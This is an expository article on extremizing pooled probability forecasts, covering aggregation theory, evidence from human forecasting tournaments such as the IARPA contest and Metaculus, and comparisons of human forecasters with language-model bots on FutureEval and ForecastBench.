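Neyman and Roughgarden also assume that the aggregator knows the prior. They measure a rule by how much it reduces squared error compared with the prior, as a share of the reduction that someone with all the experts' information would achieve. The table gives the share each rule guarantees, according to their formulas.

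| Experts | Their factor | Trust a random expert | Plain average | Extremized average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.29 | 50% | 71% | 76% |
| 5 | 1.53 | 20% | 34% | 41% |
| 10 | 1.62 | 10% | 18% | 23% |

As the number of experts grows, the factor approaches √3, or about 1.73, which is the value used in the earlier examples.

The factor of 1.62 is a compromise between situations that call for very different factors. If ten experts each see one of ten independent numbers and have to forecast the total, the right factor is 10. The plain average captures 19% of the possible improvement, and a factor of 1.62 captures 30%. If all ten see the same thing, the right factor is 1, so the plain average captures all of the possible improvement and a factor of 1.62 captures only 61%. The guarantee protects an aggregator who does not know which situation applies. An aggregator with good reason to think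 the experts saw nearly the same thing should use a factor close to 1.

The theorem also doesn't establish that 1.73 is the best factor for a large crowd. Neyman and Roughgarden prove that no rule has a better guarantee than theirs for two experts, where the factor is 1.29. For ten experts they guarantee 23%, and they show that no constant factor can guarantee more than 33%. A different factor might therefore do better in the worst case than any guarantee proved so far.

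### Does 1.73 apply to log odds?

Forecasters who use 1.73 usually multiply the mean log odds by it, which moves the forecast away from 50%. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* tentatively recommends this as a default, but acknowledges that it goes beyond what Neyman and Roughgarden proved. They studied estimates of quantities such as economic growth, and they describe extremizing probabilities as outside their setting.

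The theorem does cover one way of extremizing probabilities, which is to take their arithmetic mean and move it away from the known baseline on the probability scale. The proof applies because an event can be treated as a quantity that equals 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the adjusted mean is above 100% or below 0%, trimming it back to the limit can only reduce the squared error.

The proof doesn't apply to log odds. It requires each expert's number to equal the average of the numbers that a fully informed person would give in the same circumstances, which is true of calibrated probabilities but not of their log odds. In the earlier example of two uncorrelated forecasters, when one says 70%, someone who knew both forecasters' information would say 90% or 50% with equal chance. Those average to 70%, but averaging their log odds and converting back gives 75%.

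So the guarantee doesn't carry over to log odds. It also assumes that forecasts are pushed away from the true baseline, which may not be 50%, and it applies to squared error rather than the log score. Multiplying log odds by 1.73, which pushes forecasts away from 50%, is a rule of thumb inspired by the theorem and has to be supported by data. Neyman largely agreed after reading a draft of the post, and advised deriving the factor empirically.

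### When the baseline is unknown too

The improvement that Neyman and Roughgarden guarantee depends on knowing the baseline. They show that without it, no rule can do much better than the plain average, and for two experts no rule has a better guarantee. This is because the direction of the correction depends on the baseline. If two forecasters both say 30%, the combined forecast should be higher than 30% if they moved up from 20%, and lower if they moved down from 40%.

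Arieli and colleagues reach a similar result for two experts whose evidence is independent given the outcome. They measure a rule's regret, which is how much worse its expected Brier score is than that of someone who has all the evidence and knows how to combine it. Their rule uses the average of the two forecasts as its estimate of the baseline, then adds both experts' evidence to that baseline. Its regret is never above 0.0260, and no rule can guarantee regret below about 0.0225.

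This rule hardly extremizes. If both experts say 70%, it estimates the baseline as 70%, so the forecasts provide no evidence for moving away from it, and the result is 70%. For forecasts of 60% and 80%, the result is 72%. An aggregator who doesn't know the baseline can get close to the best possible worst-case performance without changing a forecast that the experts agree on.

Not knowing the baseline does more harm when the crowd is large. When a thousand forecasters with independent evidence all say 30%, the event is almost certain if they started from 20% and almost impossible if they started from 40%. Arieli and colleagues show that as the crowd grows, the worst case for any rule approaches that of always saying 50%.

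*Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Chen, Peng and Tang, 2026) improves the result for two experts, using a simple rule that combines their log odds to bring the regret below 0.0226. The paper also considers events that stay uncertain even when the underlying conditions are known, such as rain when a forecaster has every atmospheric measurement. When the experts' evidence is independent given those conditions, the paper's rule has a regret of 0.0255, while the older rules it tested all exceed 0.03.

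They then ask what happens if the aggregator also knows how often each expert gives each forecast. This is enough when one expert knows everything the other knows and more, because the aggregator can identify the better-informed expert and follow them. When the overlap could take any form, it doesn't help at all, and the regret stays at 0.25. For a mixed crowd, this means that finding out how much information people and language models share requires forecasts from both on the same questions, because separate records of how each group forecasts don't show it.

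### A limit on the correlation

An aggregator may know the baseline and have a rough idea of how strong the correlation could be. In *Combining Forecasts in the Presence of Ambiguity over Correlation Structures*, Levy and Razin express this idea as a number a. Any combination of outcome and evidence must be between 1/a and a times as likely as it would be if the evidence were independent given the outcome.

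For a yes-or-no event, the defensible odds then range from 1/a² to a² times the odds from adding up everyone's evidence. For two forecasts of 70% and a baseline of 50%, adding up the evidence gave 84%. If a is 1.5, the defensible range is 71% to 92%, and a cautious decision-maker would act on whichever end is worse for them.

But with many forecasters, the range can shrink until the correlation no longer seems to matter. If treated as independent, ten forecasts of 70% combine to 99.98%, and even with a = 2, the range is only 99.92% to 99.995%. Yet if all ten people had read the same article and knew nothing else, the right answer would be 70%. The limit on correlation has to loosen as the crowd grows, or the aggregator will in effect treat everyone as independent.

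Levy and Razin use the 2016 American presidential election, which Hillary Clinton lost, to illustrate the risk of ignoring correlated errors. Nate Silver, whose site FiveThirtyEight published one of the more cautious forecasts, calculated that treating polling errors in different states as independent would have raised Clinton's estimated chance of winning to 99.8%.

### Runs of one language model

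Ten runs of one language model have the same training and often read the same articles. If their evidence were identical, they would satisfy the substitutes condition, because the other runs would add nothing once one had reported. But the right factor would then be 1, and using 1.62 would lose 39% of the improvement. Satisfying the condition therefore doesn't justify extremizing the runs.

When the runs find different articles, the condition may or may not hold. News reports largely repeat each other, which produces diminishing returns. But suppose one run finds that a bill needs 60 votes, and another finds that only 57 senators will support it. The second run, without the threshold, may forecast that the bill will pass because 57 is a majority. The two facts nearly settle the question only when combined. People's evidence can be complementary in the same way, so adding people to the pool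 doesn't guarantee the condition either.

A more serious problem is that the theorem assumes each forecaster gives exactly the probability their evidence supports. Language models don't, since two runs that read identical articles can still give different answers. In a comment under the post on principled extremizing, one of the people who proved the theorem suspected that a pool needs less extremizing when its forecasts vary less, because close agreement suggests shared information. That is plausible for people, but the variation between runs of one model may be only noise, so a wide spread would be no reason to extremize more. In the earlier example of noisy runs, the formula for calibrated forecasters would give ten runs a factor of 1.22, but the right factor is 0.98.

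Shared training can also give every run the same error, such as overestimating the probability of dramatic events. Because the runs would all be wrong in the same way, the error could be detected only by comparing forecasts with past outcomes, not from the runs' average or spread.

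## Evidence from human forecasting tournaments

Most of the evidence on extremizing people's forecasts comes from one contest. From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, had five university-based teams compete to forecast world events. Each team recruited its own forecasters and submitted a daily forecast on every open question, pooled by any method it chose (Chen, Lakshmikanth and colleagues, *Good Judgment Project and the Contribution Weighted Model*). The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, was the only team left after the second year. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) count more than a million forecasts on over 500 events.

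### The tournament

A typical question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would lose office as Italy's prime minister before 2012. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the organizers wanted questions about events between a month and a year away, with reasonable forecasts between 10% and 90%. The results therefore provide little evidence about forecasts near 0% or 100%, where a large extremizing factor is most dangerous.

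*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years of the tournament, which covered 199 questions. The first year began with 2,246 volunteers, all with at least a bachelor's degree. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of four conditions: working alone, working alone but seeing the spread of other people's forecasts, discussing questions in teams of up to 25, or trading in a prediction market. Some also took a 45-minute course in probability or in thinking through scenarios. In the second year, the 60 best performers became the first superforecasters and worked together in five teams of 12.

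The tournament used Brier's original score, which adds the squared error for "yes" to the squared error for "no". This is twice the version in the table of scores above, so it runs from 0 to 2, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.5. Each question's score was an average over all the days the question was open.

### Overconfident people, cautious averages

Mellers and colleagues plotted how often people were right against how confident they were. Every point on every curve showed some overconfidence, even for superforecasters. The errors were mostly small, but people who said 100% in the first fifth of the period a question was open were right only about 70% of the time.

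Yet the project's best algorithm extremized the pooled forecast, besides giving more weight to some forecasters than others and discounting old forecasts. The project's forecasters weren't timid, although extremizing is sometimes described as a cure for timidity. The theory allows for this, because extremizing helps a large crowd whenever the members' calibration slope is larger than their forecast correlation. With a hypothetical slope of 0.9 and a correlation of 0.6, the linear factor is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, even though every member is overconfident.

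### How large a factor?

In their 2014 paper on the one-parameter aggregator, Satopää and colleagues pooled forecasts on 69 geopolitical questions. The extremized mean of the log-odds had a better Brier score than the other methods they compared. They found that the best extremizing factors ranged from about 1.16 to 3.92, which *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* treats as a confidence interval. This range is so wide that a pooled forecast of 70% becomes 73% at the lower end and 97% at the upper end.

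Baron and colleagues' first-year factors ranged from 1.78 to 3.08, with listed errors of 0.03 to 0.09 that understate the uncertainty. Those errors are standard deviations of the factor when the researchers refitted it leaving out one question at a time, and leaving out one question in eighty hardly changes the result. Multiplying them by about nine converts them to standard errors. The standard error is then about 0.3 for the more expert forecasters' median, which had a factor of 1.78, and about 0.5 for the less expert forecasters' median, which had a factor of 2.34. All four factors are still more than two standard errors above 1, which supports extremizing this crowd's forecasts. The difference between experts and non-experts is less certain, although some of the error cancels because both groups answered the same questions.

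Baron and colleagues also left out two questions, one because the outcome was a near miss and the other because it seemed misleading. The mean forecast on the second question was on the wrong side of 50%. Extremizing does the most harm on such questions, so leaving this one out raised the best extremizing factor.

Turner et al. (2014), in *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration*, got their best simple result by recalibrating each person's judgments and then averaging them in log odds. Compared with the plain average, this improved the Brier score by 26.7% and did better on 86% of individual problems. Part of the 26.7% comes from averaging in log odds rather than from recalibration.

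### Polls, markets and factors set in advance

All those factors either were chosen after the outcomes were known or came from a method with several components. A better test sets the factor using past questions and applies it to new ones. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) report such a test in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, from the tournament's fourth season, which had 136 questions. They used the first three seasons to set the factor at 1.5 for ordinary teams and 1.32 for superforecaster teams.

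The full algorithm scored 0.203 for ordinary teams, against 0.228 for a plain average of their forecasts. For superforecasters, it scored 0.156, against 0.166 for the plain average. These gains come partly from giving accurate forecasters more weight and removing stale forecasts.

In a side test, Atanasov and colleagues measured the effect of extremizing alone. Another 122 superforecasters traded in a play-money market, and the midnight price served as the day's forecast. Extremizing that price by a factor of 1.32 improved its score from 0.173 to 0.161. The best factor in hindsight, 1.75, would have improved the score only to 0.158, so 1.32, which was available in advance, captured about four fifths of the possible gain. Atanasov and colleagues give no margin of error for the improvement. Extremizing also made the scores vary more from question to question, as expected with bolder forecasts.

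The market's prices may have been underconfident partly because each trade moved them too little. Traders dealt with an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and moves it after each trade. At the setting the project used, buying 100 shares moved a price of $50 to $59.87. Atanasov and colleagues mention that a setting with larger price moves is another way to deal with underconfident prices. Extremizing may therefore have corrected for small price moves as well as for no single trader having all the information.

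*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017) reports an earlier experiment from the same tournament that compared prediction markets with polls, in which people state probabilities. More than 2,400 people were randomly assigned to markets or polls and forecast 261 events over two seasons. The analysis excluded superforecasters, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*. Market prices beat the simple mean of the polls in both seasons, but team polls beat the markets once the researchers discounted old forecasts, weighted people by past accuracy and recalibrated the result. Comparisons between a crowd of people and a rival system therefore depend on how the people's forecasts were pooled, and a plain average can understate the crowd's accuracy.

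### Why some crowds need less

The table lists the factors for four crowds, all for an average taken in probabilities.

| Crowd | Factor | Data used to set it | A pool at 70% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less expert forecasters, first year | 3.08 | The same questions | 93% |
| More expert forecasters, first year | 2.43 | The same questions | 89% |
| Ordinary teams | 1.5 | Earlier seasons | 78% |
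| Superforecaster teams | 1.32 | Earlier seasons | 75% |

Comparisons between the top and bottom halves are unreliable because the team factors apply to averages that already favor the best forecasters and the newest forecasts. Within each half, the crowd that knew more needed less extremizing.

Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters were better calibrated than trained members of ordinary teams. Better calibration alone would call for a larger extremizing factor, but the superforecaster teams had a smaller one, so individual calibration doesn't explain the difference between the two kinds of team.

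Shared information is a better explanation. Team members sent each other news articles and debated their reasoning, and superforecasters did this especially actively. They made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. Different superforecaster teams also seem to have had overlapping information. When Atanasov and colleagues pooled two of these teams at a time, the plain average scored 0.176, and when they pooled all ten, it scored 0.166. Adding the other eight teams, with over a hundred people, improved the score by only 6%, even though the teams had reasons not to share information with each other.

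Random error is a third possible explanation, since a crowd that makes smaller errors needs less correction even if its members share no information. In Baron and colleagues' model, the standard deviation of this noise, in log odds, was 2.98 for the less expert forecasters and 2.47 for the more expert ones. Noise can't fully explain the difference between these two groups, because it doesn't affect the median, which still needed a smaller factor for the more expert group. There is no matching pair of medians for ordinary and superforecaster teams, so smaller random errors may account for part of the drop from 1.5 to 1.32.

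Another weakness of the evidence on expertise is that the project's forecasters rated their own expertise on each question, from 1 to 5 (*Probability aggregation in time-series*, 2014). People who claim expertise are likely to hedge less whether or not they know more, so a smaller extremizing factor for self-declared experts could reflect their confidence as much as their knowledge. The superforecasters are the better comparison because they earned that status through accuracy.

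### The Metaculus test

Metaculus is a public website where people forecast all kinds of events and can see the community's forecast. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, by Jaime Sevilla, compares pooling rules on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from the site. The scores below are for versions of the rules that gave more weight to recent forecasts. The Brier score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better for both scores.

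| Rule | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.381 |
| Log-odds mean | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Extremized from 50%, best factor in hindsight (1.55) | 0.111 | 0.350 |
| Extremized from 50%, factor from theory (close to 1.73) | 0.111 | 0.351 |
| Extremized from 36%, factor from theory | 0.106 | 0.340 |

Extremizing the log-odds mean away from 50% improved its Brier score by 0.005. Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved the score nearly three times as much, from 0.130 without the weighting.

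Sevilla gives no margins of error, but a rough estimate is possible. If a typical pooled forecast is 20%, extremizing lowers it to 10%, and such events happen 12% of the time, the average gain over 899 questions has a standard error of about 0.002. An improvement of 0.005 is therefore probably more than luck, but the tiny difference between the fitted factor and the theoretical one is too small to be meaningful.

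The further gain from using 36% as the baseline is harder to trust. That is the share of the same 899 questions that resolved yes, which no forecaster could have known exactly in advance, and Sevilla calls using it "in a sense cheating". The share seemed fairly stable over time, which reduces the advantage of hindsight.

The direction of the adjustment is harder to explain. Compared with a baseline of 50%, a baseline of 36% raises every forecast, so a pooled forecast of 50% becomes about 60%. But in a forum discussion of the same kind of data, a commenter reported that Metaculus users had given "yes" too much probability, and that an averaging method that lowers forecasts scored slightly better than the log-odds mean. If so, raising the forecasts should have made them less accurate. Until someone reconciles the two results, the last row of the table is weak evidence for the 36% baseline.

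### The dispute over Metaculus

The same forum discussion contains the main objections to extremizing. The commenter first tried an extremizing factor of 2.5 on about 850 questions, which worsened the log score from 0.370 to 0.386 and barely changed the Brier score. Sevilla then tried a factor of 1.5, which beat the other rules. The commenter did not find this convincing, because unless a crowd is perfectly calibrated, some factor will always improve its past forecasts.

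Overfitting is a particular danger here because even an extremizing factor that worsens the overall score improves the score on most questions. One question in the first year of the IARPA tournament asked whether government forces would be involved in a deadly confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The project's best forecasters started at about 20% and lowered their estimates over the following months. In December a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer.

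Trained teams scored 1.44 on that question, about the same as a constant forecast of 15%. Extremizing by a factor of 1.5 turns 15% into 7%, which would have worsened the score to 1.73. If nobody had died, the same factor would have improved the score by only 0.035. It takes about eight uneventful questions to offset the loss from one such surprise, so a season with one fewer surprise than usual can make an excessive factor look good.

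Two results are good evidence against overfitting. The theoretical factor did as well on Metaculus as the fitted one, although nobody had tuned it to the site's questions. The superforecaster market's forecasts also improved when extremized with a factor from earlier seasons.

The commenter's next objection was that Metaculus had changed. By the site's measure, its community was 22% underconfident before 2020 and only 4% underconfident afterwards, so the commenter argued that a factor fitted to the whole record would correct for underconfidence that had largely disappeared. Sevilla replied that a community's confidence probably changes slowly, so one could refit the factor on the latest 100 questions. Sevilla also found that a factor of 1.5 still helped on the latest 330 questions, and gave a roughly 70% chance that a refitted factor would beat no extremizing on the next 100.

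The commenter tested this idea by repeatedly fitting the factor to the last 100 questions and using it on the ones that followed. Over the most recent 200 or so questions, the extremized forecast was ahead by a practically negligible margin. This is the fairest of the Metaculus tests, since it never uses a question's own outcome to choose the factor, and it gives extremizing the least support. But refitting did protect the forecast from the 22% problem, because the fitted factor moves toward 1 as the community's underconfidence shrinks.

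The commenter also argued that extremizing makes less sense when forecasters can see each other's numbers, and least of all in a betting market. Someone who has seen the community's forecast will partly repeat it, which raises the correlation between forecasts and lowers the best extremizing factor. But the best factor can stay above 1 even then. Metaculus users could see the community's forecast, and the best factor for their whole record was still about 1.5. The superforecaster traders saw the price whenever they traded, and extremizing still improved it, although the market maker may be part of the reason.

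The IARPA tournament could have tested this more directly. In its first year, some people worked alone, and others did too but could see the spread of everyone's forecasts. Mellers and colleagues report that those who saw the spread were individually more accurate. Fitting a separate extremizing factor to each group would show how much seeing other people's forecasts reduces the need to extremize.

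### Later refinements

More recent work has mostly looked for crowds and questions where a single extremizing factor works badly. Powell and colleagues started from the problem of the informed minority. Suppose the average forecast is 30% because most people say about 20% and a few say 90%. Extremizing away from 50% lowers the average, moving it further from the few, who may know something the others don't.

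Powell and colleagues' method adds a term for the skew of the forecasts, which measures whether the distribution has a longer tail on one side. A regression on past questions determines the term's size and sign, so the pooled forecast moves toward contrarians if they have tended to be right and away from them if they have tended to be wrong. Powell and colleagues report that this predicted better than common alternatives on a large set of geopolitical and general-knowledge questions, including data from the Good Judgment Project. The improvement suggests that a human crowd's average leaves out useful information about who disagrees, which no extremizing factor can recover.

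*Robust Recalibration of Aggregate Probability Forecasts Using Metabeliefs* (2024) proposes a way to estimate the baseline from which forecasts are extremized. If all forecasters start from the same mistaken probability, extremizing from 50% can make calibration worse. Forecasters therefore give their own probability and also predict what others will forecast, and the shared starting point is estimated from the two answers. This works for a single question without a record of past ones, which would suit one-off political events. However, it makes the survey longer and requires people to be reasonably good at guessing what others think.

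*Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* extends one-parameter recalibration from yes-or-no questions to whole probability distributions, such as a forecaster's probabilities for different ranges of inflation. It uses the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters as its example.

Good evidence supports using an extremizing factor above 1 for human crowds like those of the IARPA tournament, even when their members are slightly overconfident. The size of the factor depends on the crowd and how its forecasts are averaged. Applying the first-year experts' factor of 2.43 to the superforecaster teams would have turned a pooled 70% into 89%, when the teams' own record supported 75%. A crowd's own factor can also go out of date, as it did on Metaculus once the community became better calibrated.

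## Evidence from tournaments between people and machines

How far to extremize the pooled forecast of a mixed crowd depends partly on how accurate the people and the language models each are. Models with much less information than the people dilute the pooled forecast. This was probably the case in 2024, when professional forecasters were clearly more accurate than the best language-model systems. By the summer of 2026, the two groups were nearly equal in accuracy.

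### Metaculus's professionals and bots

Metaculus has run forecasting tournaments for bots since July 2024 and now calls the series FutureEval. Each bot is a program, built around one or more language models, that looks up news and submits forecasts automatically. Developers compete for $175,000 in prizes a year, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, and Metaculus also enters dozens of its own bots.

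*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the spring 2026 tournament, which had 173 bots and 297 scored questions. One question asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, and another asked whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing before March 15. A little over half were yes-or-no questions, and the rest asked for a number or a choice among several options. The bots had 90 minutes to answer each question.

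Ten professional forecasters answered a random sample of 99 of these questions. Metaculus picks these forecasters for their record on the site and for explaining their reasoning clearly. They had three days for each question, saw each other's forecasts and could discuss them in comments. The bots answered in the last 90 minutes of that period and couldn't see the professionals' forecasts.

To choose the bot team, Metaculus ranks the bots on the questions that the professionals did not answer and takes the top ten. It compares the teams on other questions, so a bot's luck in the ranking does not raise the team's score. Metaculus combines each team's forecasts without extremizing them. For yes-or-no questions, it takes the median of the members' forecasts. For multiple-choice questions, it rescales the medians to add up to 100%, and for numeric questions, it averages the members' probability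 distributions.

The head-to-head score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability / professional team's probability)

A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. If the bots' forecast is 70% and the professionals' is 80%, the score is −13 if the event happens and +41 if it doesn't. The table lists the average score for each season in which Metaculus compared the two teams.

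| Season | Average head-to-head score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team gave the actual outcomes about 18% less probability than the professionals did, as a geometric average over questions. In summer 2026 the difference was 0.3%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a two-sided p-value of 0.935, meaning that two equally good teams would be at least this far apart about 94% of the time. (The summer interval in the table is derived from that p-value.) The result is compatible with a lead of several points for either side, so it doesn't prove that the teams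 are equal, but it makes a gap like that of 2025 very unlikely.

The mix of questions also changed. Metaculus notes that the 2024 rounds had only yes-or-no questions and that the professionals' lead tends to be larger on other types, which may explain part of the bots' apparent decline in 2025. On yes-or-no questions alone, the kind that the extremizing formula covers, the bot team's score improved from −14.8 in the second quarter of 2025 to −2.51 in spring 2026, although the spring figure comes from only 63 questions.

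In the spring scores, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the average was nearly even because many of the bots' wins were larger. A bold forecaster often makes many small gains and takes a few big losses against a cautious one, as in the example of 80% against 70%. In an early round of the series, the professionals were willing to go below 2% or above 90%, while the bots stayed closer to 50%. If the bots of 2026 were still more cautious, their pooled forecast might benefit more from extremizing than the professionals' would. But the same pattern would appear if the bots had found decisive news on a few questions, and the head-to-head scores can't show which explanation is right.

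### Ten bots or all of them

In summer 2026, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, while a team of the top ten scored −0.26. The full team scored lower than the top ten did in either season of 2024, so including every bot cancelled out the improvement the best bots had made since then.

A few very inaccurate bots can't have caused this, because a median barely depends on how wrong the outliers are. A large share of the bots must have forecast the wrong outcome, or the right one with too little confidence. In the spring tournament, the best bot alone scored −4.51, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Scores worsened as teams grew beyond ten bots, then leveled off at about fifty. Metaculus adds bots in order of their record, so each new bot is usually weaker than those already in the team, but the median gives it equal weight.

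Many of the extra bots also add little new information. More than sixty of the spring entrants were Metaculus's own bots, which ran different language models with the same short prompt, and many of these used the same news service. A field of 274 bots therefore provides far fewer than 274 independent forecasts on a question.

Extremizing would help the larger team if the weaker bots had mostly leaned in the right direction but stayed too close to 50%, and would hurt it if they had often been on the wrong side of 50%. Fitting a calibration slope to the 274-bot median would show which problem was bigger, but a head-to-head score mixes the two. Selecting bots by their past record doesn't require knowing which was bigger, and it raised the team's score from −12.08 to −0.26 without any extremizing. For somebody building a mixed crowd, the choice of which bots to admit may matter more than the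 extremizing factor.

### Parity on ForecastBench

ForecastBench compares language models with superforecasters. It has two kinds of yes-or-no questions. Software generates the dataset questions from regularly updated records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of riots. Each round has 250 of these, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, and one asked whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a certain world record a month later. The market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, including Polymarket and Metaculus.

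In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced that several systems had probably drawn level with the superforecasters. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* names a system from the company Cassi AI as the best, followed by entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was behind the superforecasters' median overall, but if the two were equally accurate, chance alone would put it at least that far behind 41% of the time. For the xAI and DeepMind entries the figure is about 15%. On market questions Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters, which no system had done before. On dataset questions, 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters in a preliminary ranking.

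The superforecasters in this comparison last gave forecasts in 2024, on different questions from those the 2026 systems answered. To compare the two groups, ForecastBench adjusts every Brier score for the estimated difficulty of the questions. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that this extrapolation becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round of superforecasts for autumn 2026.

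Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project and sells superforecasters' predictions, has disputed the result. It has an obvious interest in doing so, but some of its objections are reasonable. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* says that each statistical adjustment adds uncertainty and that AI developers get several attempts. When there are many entries, the top one owes some of its rank to luck. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really dataset questions because a climate database can answer them.

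For extremizing, the most important objection is that models may copy market prices. ForecastBench has shown forecasters the current market price on market questions, and Good Judgment cites the institute's finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. A market price is already a pooled human forecast. A model that repeats it can score very well and still contribute nothing to a crowd that has seen the same market, so equal accuracy doesn't establish that a model has any private information. If such a model agrees with that crowd at 70%, that is no reason to move the forecast to 77%. Of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, 442 scored worse than the price they saw and none demonstrably beat it.

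### Unequal processing

These comparisons also combine the two sides' forecasts differently. Cassi's system collects forecasts from several models, and another language model reviews their reasoning and settles on a final number. The superforecasters' forecast is a plain median. In the IARPA tournament, extremizing the price in a superforecaster market by a factor chosen in advance improved its Brier score by about 7%. If the ForecastBench median would improve by a similar amount, superforecasters whose forecasts were combined as carefully as the models' might still be ahead.

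FutureEval has a milder version of the same problem. Metaculus's own bots each make five forecasts and submit an aggregate of them, so a median of ten bots combines forecasts that are already aggregates. The best open-source bot of spring 2026 took the median of several language models, and its maker included Grok partly because Grok's forecasts had a low correlation with the others'. Some bot makers also recalibrate or extremize their forecasts, so extremizing the bot team's combined forecast may extremize some forecasts a second time. When Metaculus asked bot makers for advice after the spring tournament, they disagreed about whether these adjustments help.

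The professionals discuss their forecasts, so their median probably needs only a mild correction, as the IARPA tournament's superforecaster teams did.

### The Metaculus Cup

People and bots also compete as individuals in the Metaculus Cup, which has about fifty questions each season. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports that two people took the top places in spring 2026 and a bot from the startup Preseen came third. On August 20, with the summer cup still under way, bots held five of the top ten places, including first, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (De Neufville, 2026), which compares these standings to exhibition results rather than a strict contest. De Neufville is a forecaster who works with Preseen and who had thought a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

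Fifty questions are too few to separate forecasters of similar skill. The ranking also favors those who answer nearly every question, which is easy for a bot. One of Metaculus's own bots finished 33rd among more than 1,100 people in the spring cup. It also ranked 33rd among the 54 competitors who answered more than three quarters of the questions, which put it below the middle of that group.

By November, Alexander (2026) had concluded in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems equal or beat top human performance on traditional forecasting questions. Researchers Alexander consulted thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock-market crash. In a mixed crowd, the machines might therefore forecast as well as the people on traditional questions but worse on conditional ones.

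Alexander also gives an example in which human and AI forecasters were wrong together. In summer 2026, top forecasters of both kinds put the chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year at 5%. AI solved one within months. Extremizing 5% with a factor of 1.73 gives 0.6%, which worsens the log score from −3.0 to −5.1. One surprise isn't enough to determine a factor, but it is a reminder that people and machines can agree because they share a mistake.

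### What a mixed team would have scored

Wilson's spring analysis doesn't report a score for the ten professionals and ten bots pooled together, or for either team's forecasts after extremizing. The Forecasting Research Institute's July comparison of the systems with the superforecasters doesn't pool them either. These organizers want to know whether people or machines forecast better, and pooling the two wouldn't answer that question.

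On any question, the log-odds mean of two forecasts gets a log score at least as good as the average of their two scores. In the published scores for the yes-or-no questions of spring 2026, the bot team trailed the professionals by 2.51 points. An equally weighted log-odds mean of the two teams' forecasts would therefore have trailed the professionals by at most about 1.3 points, and it could have beaten them.

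The mix's advantage over the teams' average score depends on how far the teams disagree. If one team says 70% and the other 80%, the advantage is 0.7 points, whether or not the event happens. For forecasts of 40% and 80%, it is 9.2 points. The average head-to-head score can be near zero in either case, because it shows which team was ahead, not how far apart their forecasts were.

The confidence intervals imply that the head-to-head score had a standard deviation across questions of about 42 points in the second quarter of 2025, but only 18 in spring 2026. This suggests that the bots caught up with the professionals partly by giving forecasts more similar to theirs, which left less disagreement for a mixture to benefit from. The summer p-value implies a wider spread again, around 30 points if the number of questions was similar, so this may not be a steady trend.

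These results don't show whether the mixture should then be extremized. Testing that would require regressing each question's outcome on its mixed forecast. Metaculus shares data with researchers on request, but a single season has too few questions for a reliable answer. The spring tournament had only 63 yes-or-no questions that both teams answered, and Baron and colleagues' first-year factors were very uncertain even with 80.

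### The Hybrid Forecasting Competition

IARPA's Hybrid Forecasting Competition ran from 2017 to 2020 and tested whether people and statistical models together could forecast better than a purely human crowd. A team led by the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute received a four-year IARPA grant to take part, according to USC Viterbi's *It's Not Magic, It's Science* (2020), and built a system called SAGE. *Operational Collective Intelligence of Humans and Machines* (2024) describes a second entrant, MATRICS. Like SAGE, it showed people machine guidance and then pooled human and machine forecasts.

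*Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) reports SAGE's results on 398 questions from April to November 2019. Most of the useful machine forecasters extrapolated a series of past numbers, such as monthly gasoline prices in Nairobi. None of the machines were language models, and they could not read the news, so they probably had less information in common with people than today's bots do.

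SAGE had 547 participants, recruited through the online job site Mechanical Turk and paid $20 a week for at least five forecasts. The researchers randomly assigned them to see historical data, to see the data and a model's forecast, or to see both with the option of adjusting the model. IARPA's evaluators ran a separate control group of 538 people on another platform, without charts or models. Seeing the model's forecast helped the most skilled participants but not the average one.

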